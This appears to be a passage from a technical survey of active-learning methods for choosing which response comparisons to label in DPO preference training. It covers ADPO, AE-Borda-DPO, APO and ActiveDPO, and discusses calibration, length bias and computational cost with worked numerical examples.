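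In the main experiment, Γ was 1.5, so ADPO requested a label whenever the predicted chance that the first response would be preferred was between 18% and 82%. All margins are zero at the start, so it requests every label until the policy has learned enough to make confident predictions.

ADPO came from a theoretical algorithm, APPO, which measures uncertainty differently. APPO assumes that a response's reward is a weighted sum of d known features. It compares the difference between the two responses' features with the differences in pairs that already have labels, and it skips the label if enough similar pairs have been labelled. If every pair differed by one unit in the same feature only, then with a standard starting value of 1, the uncertainty about the next pair would be 1 before any labels and 1/√100, or 0.1, after 99.

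For APPO, Ji and colleagues proved bounds on the number of labels and on regret, meaning the total reward lost by not choosing the best response each time. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret bound is proportional to d²/Δ and the label bound to d²/Δ², where Δ is the smallest gap in reward between the best response to a prompt and any worse one. Neither bound grows with the number of rounds. But halving Δ quadruples the label bound, and the gap between the two best responses to an open-ended prompt could be extremely small. The developer also has to know Δ to set the threshold, or find a good threshold by trial and error.

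ADPO lacks an important property of APPO, whose uncertainty about the goldfish poems would fall as labels on similar pairs came in, even if the labellers split evenly. In that case, ADPO's margin would stay near zero, so it would keep requesting labels for such poems. The researchers say that their theoretical analysis doesn't apply directly to ADPO.

The ADPO experiments used a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons. The average in the table covers six benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and GSM8K, which tests school mathematics.

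| Training | Labels used | Average | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0 | 57.3 | 40.4 | 27.9 |
| DPO, intermediate checkpoint | 35,700 | 58.6 | 41.4 | 30.2 |
| DPO, full dataset | 62,000 | 58.7 | 41.9 | 29.7 |
| ADPO, Γ = 1.0 | 16,000 | 58.1 | 48.4 | 20.4 |
| ADPO, Γ = 1.3 | 24,000 | 58.6 | 47.6 | 24.4 |
| ADPO, Γ = 1.5 | 32,000 | 59.0 | 45.5 | 28.5 |
| ADPO, Γ = 1.8 | 43,000 | 58.8 | 43.2 | 29.3 |

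With Γ at 1.5, ADPO did slightly better than full DPO while using about half the labels. But ordinary DPO had already made nearly all its gains after 35,700 labels, so stopping early would have saved almost as many labels. ADPO's lead comes entirely from TruthfulQA. On the other five benchmarks, full DPO averages 62.0 and ADPO 61.7.

ADPO's gains seem to come from its pseudo-labels. When the researchers discarded the confident comparisons instead of pseudo-labelling them, the average fell to between 58.4 and 58.5, even with 38,000 to 43,000 collected labels.

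### When the policy labels its own mistakes

Suppose the policy favours the worse response by a margin of 3. A labeller's correction would have a weight of 0.95, but ADPO doesn't collect one. It trains on the policy's own prediction instead, which has a weight of 0.05 and moves the margin further in the wrong direction. Each of these updates is small, but nothing in the training counteracts them on that comparison.

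Even a perfectly calibrated policy would be wrong 18% of the time at a margin of exactly 1.5. With Γ set to 1.5, ADPO used about 30,000 pseudo-labels, so up to about 5,500 could have been wrong, or more if the policy was overconfident.

Geng and colleagues' experiments with weak models showed that DPO can tolerate many wrong labels when the preferred responses are better on average. A policy's mistakes are more dangerous when they are systematic. For example, if a policy always prefers confident-sounding arithmetic, training on its pseudo-labels will strengthen that preference.

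The GSM8K scores are consistent with this worry. With Γ at 1.0, the policy supplied about three quarters of the labels itself, and its score fell to 20.4, well below its starting score. Ji and colleagues suggest that overfitting and unstable training may explain ADPO's weaker benchmark results, but the experiment can't separate these effects from self-reinforced mistakes.

ADPO and Active Preference Learning make opposite choices about every comparison in the next table. The last column shows another rule, which measures disagreement among several policies.

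| Comparison | Size of margin | Active Preference Learning | ADPO | Disagreement among policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two goldfish poems, labellers split | 0 | Skips it | Buys a label | Skips it |
| Two indemnity clauses, too little data | 0 | Skips it | Buys a label | Buys a label |
| Policy confident and right | 3 | Buys a label | Uses the policy's verdict | Skips it |
| Policy confident and wrong | 3 | Buys a label | Uses the policy's verdict | Buys a label only if the other policies don't share the mistake |

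Active Preference Learning selects the comparison that gives the most useful correction, but it also selects comparisons that the policy has already learned. ADPO leaves those out, but it misses the most useful correction and selects the poems for labelling. Selecting by the margin alone can't do better, because the margin is the same in both rows of each pair.

### Upper and lower bounds from dropout

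Mehta and colleagues chose DPO so that they could use the policy's own uncertainty, and they tried to measure how far its predictions could be off. Their method, AE-Borda-DPO, first scores each response with the Borda function, which gives the chance that a labeller would prefer that response to a randomly drawn alternative. If there are three possible alternatives, and the chances of beating them are 90%, 60% and 30%, the response's Borda value is the average, 60%.

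In the theoretical version, every possible response is equally likely to be the alternative. This would be useless for language because almost all strings of tokens are nonsense, and any sensible response would be preferred to them. The practical version therefore samples the alternatives from the fine-tuned model that DPO starts with.

The method then calculates an optimistic and a pessimistic Borda value for each response. The score for a prompt is

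highest optimistic value − highest pessimistic value

Here is an example with two prompts and two responses to each:

| Prompt | Response | Pessimistic value | Optimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| First | B | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Second | C | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Second | D | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The first prompt scores 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and the second scores 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. Response D has the widest range, but even its optimistic value is below C's pessimistic one. Learning more about D couldn't change which response is best, so the rule ranks the first prompt higher. For that prompt, it picks A, which has the highest optimistic value, and pairs it with a random response from the starting model.

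The researchers estimated the bounds using dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units. They added a dropout layer near the output, ran the policy several times with different units off, and recorded the mean and standard deviation of each token's log-probability. The upper bound for a response is the sum, over its tokens, of the mean plus four standard deviations, and the lower bound is the same sum with the four standard deviations subtracted. Putting these bounds into the implicit reward gives the optimistic and pessimistic values.

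Dropout needs little extra memory because all the runs use the same weights. Mehta and colleagues also considered ensembles and epistemic networks. Epistemic networks, which add layers to represent uncertainty, performed about as well as dropout in the team's first trials but used more memory.

### What the proof and the experiments support

The method has a theoretical guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's shortfall in reward on its worst prompt is at most of the order of

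(L / √T) × (B + Φ × √log(1/δ))

T is the number of labels, and B limits how complicated the reward and Borda functions can be. L relates differences in reward to differences in Borda value, and Φ is the most information that T observations could give about the reward. In the simplest case, where rewards are linear in d features, Φ grows like d log T and the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to log T / √T, so quadrupling the number of labels nearly halves the bound.

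This guarantee applies to kernel regression, a statistical method that estimates smooth functions and has a proven formula for the uncertainty of its estimates. The guarantee doesn't cover language models. AE-Borda-DPO replaces that formula with dropout, changes how alternatives are drawn, and chooses prompts in batches.

The researchers ran eight experiments with language models. They trained GPT-2 on four datasets: helpful and harmless dialogue, Reddit answers, haikus, and questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. They also trained Pythia 2.8B on the dialogue and quiz data, and Llama 3 8B on the Reddit answers and haikus. GPT-4o mini labelled the comparisons, and GPT-4o judged each pair of results in both orders.

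AE-Borda-DPO generally did better than choosing prompts and responses at random, especially later in training. The researchers call the results "somewhat noisy with high standard error" because they could not run many repetitions. On the quiz data, the win rate hardly improved with either method, so they looked instead at how often the policy declined to answer when it would have been wrong. The policy trained with AE-Borda-DPO declined more often in these cases, but the rate was low for both methods.

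The comparison also doesn't isolate the value of the uncertainty estimate, because AE-Borda-DPO changes both the prompts and the responses. It pairs a promising response with a random one, which tends to create a gap in quality. Rules that seek such gaps have produced good data for DPO without measuring the policy's uncertainty, so the pairing might explain part of the gain.

*POETS* (2026), which proposes an ensemble of policies instead, calls dropout a weak proxy for epistemic uncertainty because it doesn't move from high initial uncertainty to confident convergence. The developer sets the dropout rate, which stays the same however many labels arrive, so the runs may still disagree about a comparison that has been labelled a thousand times.

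Mehta and colleagues checked their estimates on 20,560 quiz questions. The fine-tuned model's log-probabilities varied most across dropout runs for incorrect answers. They varied less for correct answers, provided that the model did not decline to answer. The researchers conclude that the estimate is at least correlated with what the model has learned. But they tested factual knowledge before any preference training, and a policy that answers factual questions correctly can still be uncertain about which of two good explanations people would prefer.

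### Why length distorts the scores

The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so response length affects all three measures. For example, if the average log-probability per token is −1 for responses of 20 tokens and −0.2 for responses of 200, the entropies are 20 and 40. The longer responses look twice as uncertain, although their tokens are far more predictable on average.

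Margins have a similar problem. Suppose training has made every token in one response slightly more likely, by 0.1 on the log scale, and every token in the other slightly less likely by the same amount. With β at 0.2, the value Muldrew and colleagues used, the results depend heavily on length:

| Length of each response | Difference in log-probability changes | Margin | Predicted preference |
|---|---|---|---|
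| 20 tokens | 4 | 0.8 | 69% |
| 200 tokens | 40 | 8 | 99.97% |

Active Preference Learning would choose the longer pair for labelling. ADPO, with Γ at 1.5, would request a label for the shorter pair and accept the policy's prediction for the longer one. Repeating the same slight change of style 200 times hardly justifies near certainty, even though a longer response gives the policy more to judge.

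Dropout bounds grow faster than they should because adding up the tokens' standard deviations assumes that all their errors go in the same direction. Suppose each of 100 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.05. The sum is 5, and the bound, at four times the sum, is 20. With β at 0.1, each implicit reward can be off by 2 either way. If two such responses start with equal rewards, the bounds on the predicted preference are 2% and 98%. If the errors were independent, the response's standard deviation would be only 0.5, and the bounds would be 40% and 60%. For long responses, the method could therefore treat nearly every prompt as extremely uncertain.

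Averaging uncertainty over all the tokens in a response removes the direct effect of length, but it can hide uncertainty about a single important token. In a 200-token indemnity clause, the model might be uncertain only about the word "not", and the 199 easy predictions would keep the average low. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) averages only over the most uncertain positions in a response, which is a sensible compromise.

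### Are the policy's probabilities too confident?

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Expected calibration error measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Calibration matters most for ADPO, because its threshold relies on a margin of 1.5 meaning about the same thing throughout training.

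Preference tuning can make calibration worse. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested three models trained with DPO on multiple-choice questions and found calibration errors of 16 to 20 percentage points. The version of Llama 3.1 8B tuned with the Tulu recipe, for instance, answered 62% of the questions correctly, with an error of 19.5 points. These figures probably overstate the typical problem, since the researchers deliberately chose poorly calibrated models and found that Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B was decently calibrated.

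*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning with DPO by training Qwen3 4B on the same data with each method. Supervised fine-tuning gave well-calibrated confidence, while DPO made calibration worse. However, the preference pairs were unusual because the preferred response was always the correct answer and, for some tasks, the other response was an empty string. When the verdicts never vary, the DPO objective keeps rewarding higher confidence.

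Xiao and colleagues point to preference collapse, in which the trained policy generates the preferred response, rather than the other one, more often than the share of people who prefer it would justify. This is a problem for measures of uncertainty that use the policy's raw probabilities, such as entropy. It is weaker evidence of a problem with the margin.

The earlier example of a prompt with two possible responses shows why. With β at 0.1, a difference of 1 in reward made the best policy write one response about 22,000 times as often as the other, although only 73% of labellers would prefer it. DPO's formula produces preference collapse here even when the implicit reward predicts labellers' verdicts exactly.

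The margins may still be overconfident. Most comparisons have only one verdict, and the loss on one verdict keeps falling as its margin grows. Long training can therefore push a prediction towards 100% when labellers would split 70 to 30. Muldrew and colleagues trained for 50 or 70 passes over the data in each round, which is long enough for this to happen. The policy also usually wrote both responses it assesses, which *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) identifies as a source of miscalibration in instruction-tuned models.

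Temperature scaling, a simple remedy, divides a model's raw scores by one constant, chosen on held-out data. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, it reduced the errors of the three DPO models to between 7 and 11 points, while fine-tuning on questions from the same subjects reduced them to between 2 and 7. *TUR-DPO* (2026) reports lower calibration error than ordinary DPO when training gives less weight to unreliable comparisons.

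Dividing all margins by a constant wouldn't change their order, so Active Preference Learning would still select the same comparisons, but it would change which ones fall below ADPO's threshold. Before trusting that threshold, a team could buy labels for a few hundred random comparisons and check how often the policy is right at each size of margin. The sample has to be random because ADPO only collects labels for small margins, which can't be used to find mistakes at large ones.

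### Using several models

Developers can get the several sets of predictions they need to measure disagreement without storing several complete language models. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* adds several adapters (small sets of extra weights) to a single frozen model and scores each response with all of them. *Soft Specialists* (2026) applies DPO to an ensemble whose members each make a prediction about a comparison, and treats their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty.

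Disagreement between ensemble members isn't always a sign of too little data. The training in *Soft Specialists* lets different members account for different preferences, so they might disagree because the labellers did. More labels would not remove that kind of disagreement.

Agreement within an ensemble can also mislead, when all its members are missing the same information. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the epistemic uncertainty that an ensemble can detect from the part it cannot. It predicts that the detectable share grows with model size, which is encouraging for anyone tuning large models.

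Like ADPO, AERO (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) collects some labels and predicts the rest, but it uses a reward ensemble to decide which to collect. The policy generates 20 responses to each prompt, and each member of the ensemble votes for the one it scores highest. AERO calculates the entropy of the votes, which is 0 if all members choose the same response and about 0.69 if they split evenly between two. It then divides each batch of prompts into high-entropy and low-entropy groups at the boundary that separates them most clearly, rather than at a fixed threshold like ADPO's.

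For high-entropy prompts, AERO asks the labeller for a label. For the others, it takes the pair on which the ensemble's average prediction is most confident and uses that prediction as a pseudo-label. The policy trains on both kinds of label, but the ensemble trains only on the labeller's. Singhal and colleagues warn that an ensemble trained on its own pseudo-labels would gradually corrupt its estimates. ADPO can't keep pseudo-labels out of its predictor's training, because the model it trains also makes the predictions.

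With the same number of labels, AERO reached higher win rates on new responses than ordinary DPO, and somewhat higher ones than SEA, the earlier method that combines a reward ensemble with DPO. The main tests used models of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters with three seeds each. The reward model that supplied the labels was also used to compute the win rates, which may inflate the results of methods that learn to imitate it.

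AERO is also designed to avoid paying for labels on pairs like the goldfish poems. It discards a pair if the average entropy of the members' individual predictions is above 0.6, where the maximum is 0.69. This excludes any pair on which every member predicts between 29% and 71%. The two indemnity clauses from the BALD example would pass, because each member's prediction is confident and the average entropy is only 0.33. Early in training, though, members may predict close to 50% because they have seen too few labels, and the filter would then discard comparisons that they still need to learn from.

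## How can gradients show which comparisons add something new?

A margin shows which response the policy favours, but not whether a new label would repeat what the policy has already learned from earlier ones. Gradients give more information about this because they show how a label would change the policy's parameters. Optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics about choosing which measurements to take, provides a rule for selecting comparisons from their gradients.

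### A direction for every comparison

Each comparison has a vector, which is the difference between the gradients of its two implicit rewards:

φ = ∇r̂(x, A) − ∇r̂(x, B) = β × (∇ log π(A|x) − ∇ log π(B|x))

The gradient of the margin, φ, has one entry for each of the policy's parameters, and each entry gives the effect of a small change in that parameter on the margin. The reference policy is frozen, so it contributes nothing to φ. The verdict affects only the sign and size of the DPO step along φ, so developers can compute φ before anyone has judged the comparison.

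Labelled comparisons accumulate in an information matrix:

V = λI + φ₁φ₁ᵀ + φ₂φ₂ᵀ + …

Here I is the identity matrix, λ is a small positive number that makes V invertible, and φφᵀ is the grid of products of every pair of entries in φ. V grows in the directions that the labelled comparisons cover. The score of a candidate is its norm under the inverse of V:

‖φ‖_V⁻¹ = √(φᵀ V⁻¹ φ)

This score is the length of φ after shrinking it in the directions V already covers. The rule picks the candidate with the highest score.

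Suppose a policy has only two parameters, one controlling how often it cites sources and the other how formal its tone is. With λ = 1, the first labelled comparison is about sources and has φ = (2, 0). V is then diagonal with entries 5 and 1, so the rule divides the square of a candidate's first entry by 5 and the square of its second entry by 1.

| Candidate | φ | Score before any labels | After a label on sources | After another label, on tone |
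|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses differ in sources | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Responses differ in tone | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |

After the first comparison about sources is labelled, a comparison about tone ranks above a second one about sources, even though the second sources comparison has a gradient vector twice as long. Once the tone comparison is labelled too, the remaining sources comparison ranks first.

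Statisticians call this approach D-optimal design, after the determinant of V. In the example, the determinant is 5 × 1 = 5 after the first label. Another comparison about sources would raise it to 9, and the one about tone would raise it to 10. A larger determinant means the labels leave a smaller volume of plausible parameter values. Finding the best set of comparisons is hard, so practical methods add one at a time. At each step, the candidate with the highest score also raises the determinant most.

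The score falls as labels accumulate, whichever responses they favour, like the uncertainty measure in Ji and colleagues' APPO. But it doesn't measure whether a new direction matters. A garbled prompt might produce an unusual gradient and a high score, even if no user would send anything like it.

### Predictable verdicts add less

So far V has counted every label equally, but a verdict that the policy can predict teaches it less. Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, worked out the correction for a simplified policy. Each labelled comparison adds

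p(1 − p) φφᵀ

where p is the predicted chance that the labeller prefers the first response. The sum over all labels is the Fisher information, which Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a course, presents together with optimal design as the central tool for choosing comparisons.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a tie and 0.0475 when p is 0.95, so a comparison with a 95% predictable verdict adds only 19% as much information as a tie. This can change the ranking. Suppose the policy gives either verdict on sources a probability of 0.5, but gives one verdict on tone a probability of 0.95. If we scale the factor so that a tie counts in full, the tone comparison scores 0.44 instead of 1 after the first label, and the second comparison about sources ranks first with 0.89.

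When the policy's predictions are accurate, the expected weight of a label is exactly twice this factor. When the policy is confidently wrong, the expected weight is large but the factor is small, because the factor depends only on what the policy predicts. At the start of DPO every p is 0.5, so the factor doesn't affect which comparisons are chosen first.

### Why random choice can miss a direction

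*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to reward models. Its method, APO, assumes that a response's reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, such as the vector that a language model produces just before its last layer. The gradient of such a reward is the feature vector, so φ is the difference between the two responses' features. APO searches over prompts as well as pairs of responses and picks the comparison with the highest score.

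Choosing prompts at random can provably fail badly. In one example with 10,001 prompts, all but the last have φ = (1, 0), and the last has φ = (−0.5, 0.87). The first response is better for every prompt. If 100 prompts are chosen at random for labelling, there is at least a 98% chance that none of them is the last prompt and that every label favours the first response. The fitted reward function then ranks the responses to that last prompt the wrong way round.

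An active rule would select the odd prompt almost immediately. With λ = 1 and one label on a common prompt, another common prompt scores 0.71 and the odd one scores 0.94.

Das and colleagues judge a policy by its worst prompt, which makes the failure look worse than it is. The mistake would barely change an average over all 10,001 prompts. Whether it matters depends on whether the odd prompt represents a rare but dangerous request or junk.

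APO's shortfall in reward on the worst prompt provably shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of labels, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound on this shortfall also grows with √κ, where κ is the largest possible value of 1 / (p(1 − p)) for any comparison. If some verdicts could be 99% predictable, the bound is about five times as large as if every comparison were a tie.

This theoretical version of APO includes the factor p(1 − p) for comparisons that already have labels, but not for the candidates. The version that Das and colleagues ran omits the factor entirely because updating the matrix then takes less computation.

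In an experiment on film reviews with GPT-2, a reward model trained on 5% of the comparisons, chosen by APO, was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. Each kind of reward model was then used to train a policy with PPO. In 60% of cases, the policy based on 10% of the comparisons, chosen by APO, beat the policy based on a random 40%.

A second test, on dialogue with Gemma-2B, gave the same 60% win rate. But the researchers had built the pool of 8,000 comparisons so that more than half had a small gap in reward, where they expected random choice to do badly. Both experiments show that APO can select good data for a reward model, but neither used DPO, so they don't show whether its choices suit direct training of the policy.

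### A wide interval can still give a clear answer

A score based on V measures how uncertain a reward difference is, but not how large the difference is. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue that leaving out the size wastes labels if the aim is to predict which response people prefer.

Suppose the estimated difference in one comparison is 3, give or take 2, and in another it is 0.2, give or take 0.5. The first range is wider, from 1 to 5, but it is entirely above zero, so it's already clear which response is better. We still don't know which is better in the second comparison, because its range runs from −0.3 to 0.7. Choosing comparisons only by the width of the range would mean picking the first.

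Zhao and Jun therefore divide the width by the distance from a tie. The ratio is 0.67 for the clear comparison and 2.5 for the unclear one. Their design distributes labels across the comparisons to make the largest ratio as small as possible, and includes p(1 − p) in the information matrix. The true distances are unknown, so the algorithm has to estimate them from the labels collected so far. Zhao and Jun also propose a simpler greedy method that combines the same idea with uncertainty sampling, without solving an optimisation problem.

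Their guarantee bounds the number of labels needed to predict every preference in the pool correctly with high probability. Unlike the earlier bounds, it depends on how hard the pool is. Its leading term is close to the theoretical minimum when no verdict is too predictable. They report better accuracy than existing methods on real and synthetic data, and better results when the reward model picks the best of several responses.

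Predicting every preference correctly is demanding. The theory excludes exact ties, but near ties need a great many labels, because halving a comparison's distance from a tie roughly quadruples the number required. If 51% of readers prefer one goldfish poem to another, it takes about 9,600 independent verdicts to establish this with 95% confidence. A reward model might occasionally need such fine distinctions, but DPO benefits little from them. Melikidze and colleagues' results suggest that DPO learns better from pairs with a clear gap in quality, so Zhao and Jun's design could spend much of a DPO labelling budget on less useful comparisons.

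### Design for the policy itself

Kveton and colleagues applied D-optimal design, previously used for reward models, to DPO. They treat the policy as log-linear, meaning the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of features plus a constant for each prompt. The features come from the network's last hidden layer. Apart from the factor β, φ is then the difference between two vectors produced by a forward pass, so it can be computed without backpropagation.

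The method is called ADPO, a name Ji and colleagues also gave to a different method. It applies p(1 − p) to both the labelled comparisons and the candidates. In theory, it retrains the policy after every label and scores the whole pool, but in the experiments it retrained only when the number of labels reached a power of two, and it scored 256 random candidates at each step.

Another version, ADPO+, starts with a pool that already has labels, uses all the labels to estimate p, and then selects a subset for training. This can reduce computation when a dataset is too large to train on in full, but it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

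Kveton and colleagues proved that the largest error in any margin shrinks in proportion to d/√n, again ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features and n is the number of labels. The error is measured against the policy that DPO would learn from the whole pool, not against what people really want. The proof assumes that the pool always contains enough variety, and they do not bound the constant in that assumption.

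The guarantee is too loose to help at the scale of a language model. The tests used 4,096 features (d) and at most 5,000 comparisons. With 4,096 labelled comparisons (n), d/√n is 64, but the theorem's assumptions already limit the error to 2 when β is 1.

The method worked well in simulations that matched the theory. The simulations used 65,536 artificial comparisons with 384 features, made from an image dataset. ADPO+ needed fewer than 8,192 comparisons to reduce the largest error as far as random selection did with 32,768. The version that starts without labels came second on this measure.

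With real language models, the advantage was less clear. The tests used Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3 on 5,000 comparisons from Nectar, a public preference dataset. ADPO+ was clearly best on average margin and loss. The version without labels was among the best three of five methods when the sample was large. The trend was least clear for accuracy at picking the preferred response, which the researchers attribute to many pairs being of similar quality. They didn't test the responses that the trained policies wrote, and better margins don't guarantee better responses.

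Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues extended optimal design from pairs to longer lists in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*. This could be useful when labellers rank several responses at once, as they did for InstructGPT.

### Weighing both possible verdicts

Since nobody knows the verdict in advance, a rule can also compute the gradient for each possible label and combine them. Belakaria, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) do this in *Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF*, using a measure from finance. The Sharpe ratio is an investment's average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns, so it is higher when returns are high and predictable.

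A simple version treats the size of the DPO step as the return. If the labeller chooses the response that the policy gives probability p, the step has size (1 − p) × ‖φ‖, and otherwise it has size p × ‖φ‖. Using the policy's predictions as the odds, the ratio is

2√(p(1 − p)) / |1 − 2p|

This is 0.48 when p is 0.95 and 1.73 when p is 0.75. It grows without limit as p approaches 0.5, because both verdicts then produce a step of the same size.

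The length of φ cancels because it appears in both the average and the standard deviation. This ratio alone would rank comparisons only by how close they are to a tie. The goldfish poems would still go to the labeller, and an extra term, such as one based on V, would be needed to detect a direction that earlier labels had covered.

### How ActiveDPO uses gradients

ActiveDPO, the method of Lin and colleagues, uses gradients from throughout the network rather than only the last layer's features. In their experiments, each round went as follows:

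1. Draw 1,000 prompts at random and have the latest policy write three responses to each. Each prompt gives three pairs, so the pool contains 3,000 comparisons.
2. Compute the gradient of each response's implicit reward, compress it, and scale it to a length of 1.
3. Pick the comparison with the highest score under the inverse of V, add its φφᵀ to V, and repeat until there are 50.
4. Send these 50 comparisons to the labeller, train the policy on them with DPO, and start the next round.

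The rule can update V within a batch because V doesn't contain verdicts. Once it picks a comparison, similar ones lose value, which avoids the near-duplicates that BALD put into its batches. ActiveDPO leaves out p(1 − p), so it neither favours ties nor passes over a comparison just because the policy is confident.

The compression is necessary because a full gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. Lin and colleagues use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. This reduces the gradient to 1% to 2% of the model's size. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that is still at least 70 million numbers per response.

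They then multiply each gradient by a random matrix that reduces it to 8,192 numbers. This random projection approximately preserves the inner products between gradients, which the scores depend on. The gradients of 3,000 responses then take about 25 million numbers to store instead of at least 210 billion. Using fewer dimensions made the trained policies worse, and using more did not improve them.

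Scaling the gradients to a length of 1 also affects which pairs the rule picks, because the length of φ then depends only on the angle between the two responses' gradients. It is 1.41 if the gradients are perpendicular and close to zero if they point in nearly the same direction. Two indemnity clauses that differ only by the word "not" would therefore probably get a low score. This may protect the policy from likelihood displacement, but it could also mean that nobody labels an important distinction.

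### What the error bound covers

The selection rule comes from a bound on the error in the implicit reward. With high probability, for every comparison,

|(r̂(A) − r̂(B)) − (r(A) − r(B))| ≤ ν × ‖φ‖_V⁻¹ + ε

where r is the true reward, r̂ is the estimate, and ν is the same for every comparison. Here φ also includes a scaling for the width of the network. The bound says that the estimated reward difference can be far from the true one only if the comparison's score is high or ε is large. Labelling the comparison with the highest score therefore attacks the largest possible error.

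Das and colleagues assumed rewards were linear in fixed features. Lin and colleagues allow non-linear rewards, but their proof assumes an extremely wide, fully connected network. Training changes each parameter of such a network so little that the gradients stay almost constant. The network then behaves like a linear model with its gradients as features, so the older theory applies. The remaining error, ε, shrinks slowly as the network gets wider, and halving it takes 64 times the width, ignoring a logarithmic factor.

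The proof covers fully connected networks, but language models are transformers. Extending it to transformers would take two results about very wide networks. Researchers have already shown that the relationships between a transformer's gradients stay constant during training, but there is no general proof that a trained transformer's predictions approach a statistical model called a Gaussian process. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this gap and cite experiments in which large networks behave roughly as the theory predicts.

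The experiments also depart from the theorem, which adds a regularisation term to the loss. They use ordinary DPO, compressed gradients and a fixed length. The bound explains the rule's form, but it doesn't guarantee that a language model's errors will stay within that bound.

### Results with ActiveDPO

Lin and colleagues compared ActiveDPO with random choice, APO and Active Preference Learning on Reddit summaries and on WebGPT, a dataset of long answers to questions. They used Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B. ActiveDPO's policies generally earned the highest average rewards, although in one case the methods were about equal by the last round. Its advantage in win rate appeared mostly in the last few rounds.

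These results have an important weakness. For each dataset, a public reward model trained on human preferences both supplied the labels and scored the final responses. The results therefore show that ActiveDPO learns a reward model's preferences, including any mistaken ones, with fewer labels. They don't show that people would like the responses better. Each evaluation also used only 100 prompts.

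The margin-based rule, Active Preference Learning, did well with Gemma but worse than random choice with Llama-2. Lin and colleagues suggest that large margins indicate confident mistakes early in training, but later belong mostly to comparisons that the policy already gets right. This explanation fits the expected-weight formula. However, it can't account for the advantage they also report from the first batch with Llama-2, because all margins are zero before training.

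They add that selection methods tend to differ less with larger models and with very noisy data. All three models are small by current standards, so the advantage may be smaller for the models developers train today.

### Does length help or hurt a comparison's score?

Lin and colleagues scale the gradients partly to remove the effect of response length, but they describe that effect in opposite ways. They introduce the scaling by citing earlier work in which longer texts had smaller gradients, and conclude that the unscaled rule would favour short responses. In their results, however, they say that longer responses tend to have larger gradients, so the unscaled rule would favour long ones.

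Both descriptions can be true, but of different quantities. Suppose each token contributes a gradient of length 1 in an independent direction:

| Tokens in the response | Length of the summed gradient | Length of the average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 400 | 20 | 0.05 |

DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so a bias towards long responses seems more likely. Ordinary fine-tuning often averages the loss over tokens, which would produce a bias towards short ones.

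Scaling removes the bias in gradient length under either description. It consistently improved the results for Gemma on WebGPT but made little difference on Reddit summaries, probably because the summaries vary less in length. Measuring gradient length against response length would have shown which description is right.

### The price of a backward pass

A forward pass is enough to compute a response's probability or its vector, but a gradient also requires a backward pass. The table compares how much computation four methods need to score a response, excluding the computation needed to generate it.

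| Method | What it measures | Factor p(1 − p) | Passes for each response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Preference Learning | Size of the margin | Not used | Forward through the policy and the reference policy |
| APO, practical version | Features from a separate or frozen model | Not used | Forward, reusable in later rounds |
| Kveton and colleagues' ADPO | Features from the policy's last layer | Labelled comparisons and candidates | Forward, reusable while the features stay fixed |
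| ActiveDPO | Gradients from LoRA weights | Not used | Forward and backward through the policy, in every round |

Lin and colleagues say that passes through the language model take up most of ActiveDPO's selection time. Graphics processors multiply by the random matrix quickly, even though that step requires more computation in theory. As the policy changes, the method also has to recompute the gradients of labelled comparisons, because V depends on those gradients.

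ActiveDPO computes gradients for 3,000 new responses to choose 50 comparisons, which is 60 responses for each label. If each response has 500 tokens and the policy has 7 billion parameters, computing the gradients for one label takes roughly 10^15 operations, or about 13 seconds on a processor that sustains 100 trillion operations a second. That costs almost nothing compared with a lawyer's time, but it could cost about as much as a synthetic label priced at one or two cents. A policy 100 times as large would need about 20 minutes of processor time for each label.

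For such a policy, last-layer features would be an attractive substitute because a forward pass provides them, but they may miss changes that training makes in earlier layers. Lin and colleagues didn't compare their method with Kveton and colleagues' method, so their results can't show whether the backward pass leads to better choices.

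## Where should the responses to be compared come from?

An acquisition function can choose only among responses that already exist. If every draft of an indemnity clause contains the same loophole, no rule for picking comparisons will help train the policy to close it.

Basic DPO gets feedback only on the labelled comparisons, so the way developers generate the responses limits what the policy can learn. The source of the responses matters less when there is a reward model, which can score new responses throughout training.

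### Fixed datasets, new responses and other models

The cheapest source is a public dataset, which may already have labels. But other models usually wrote those responses, so they may not contain the mistakes that the policy being trained makes. Responses sampled from the policy itself do contain them, though they go out of date as training changes the policy. Developers can also generate responses with other models, as Melikidze and colleagues did with 30, to get good answers that the policy would almost never write.

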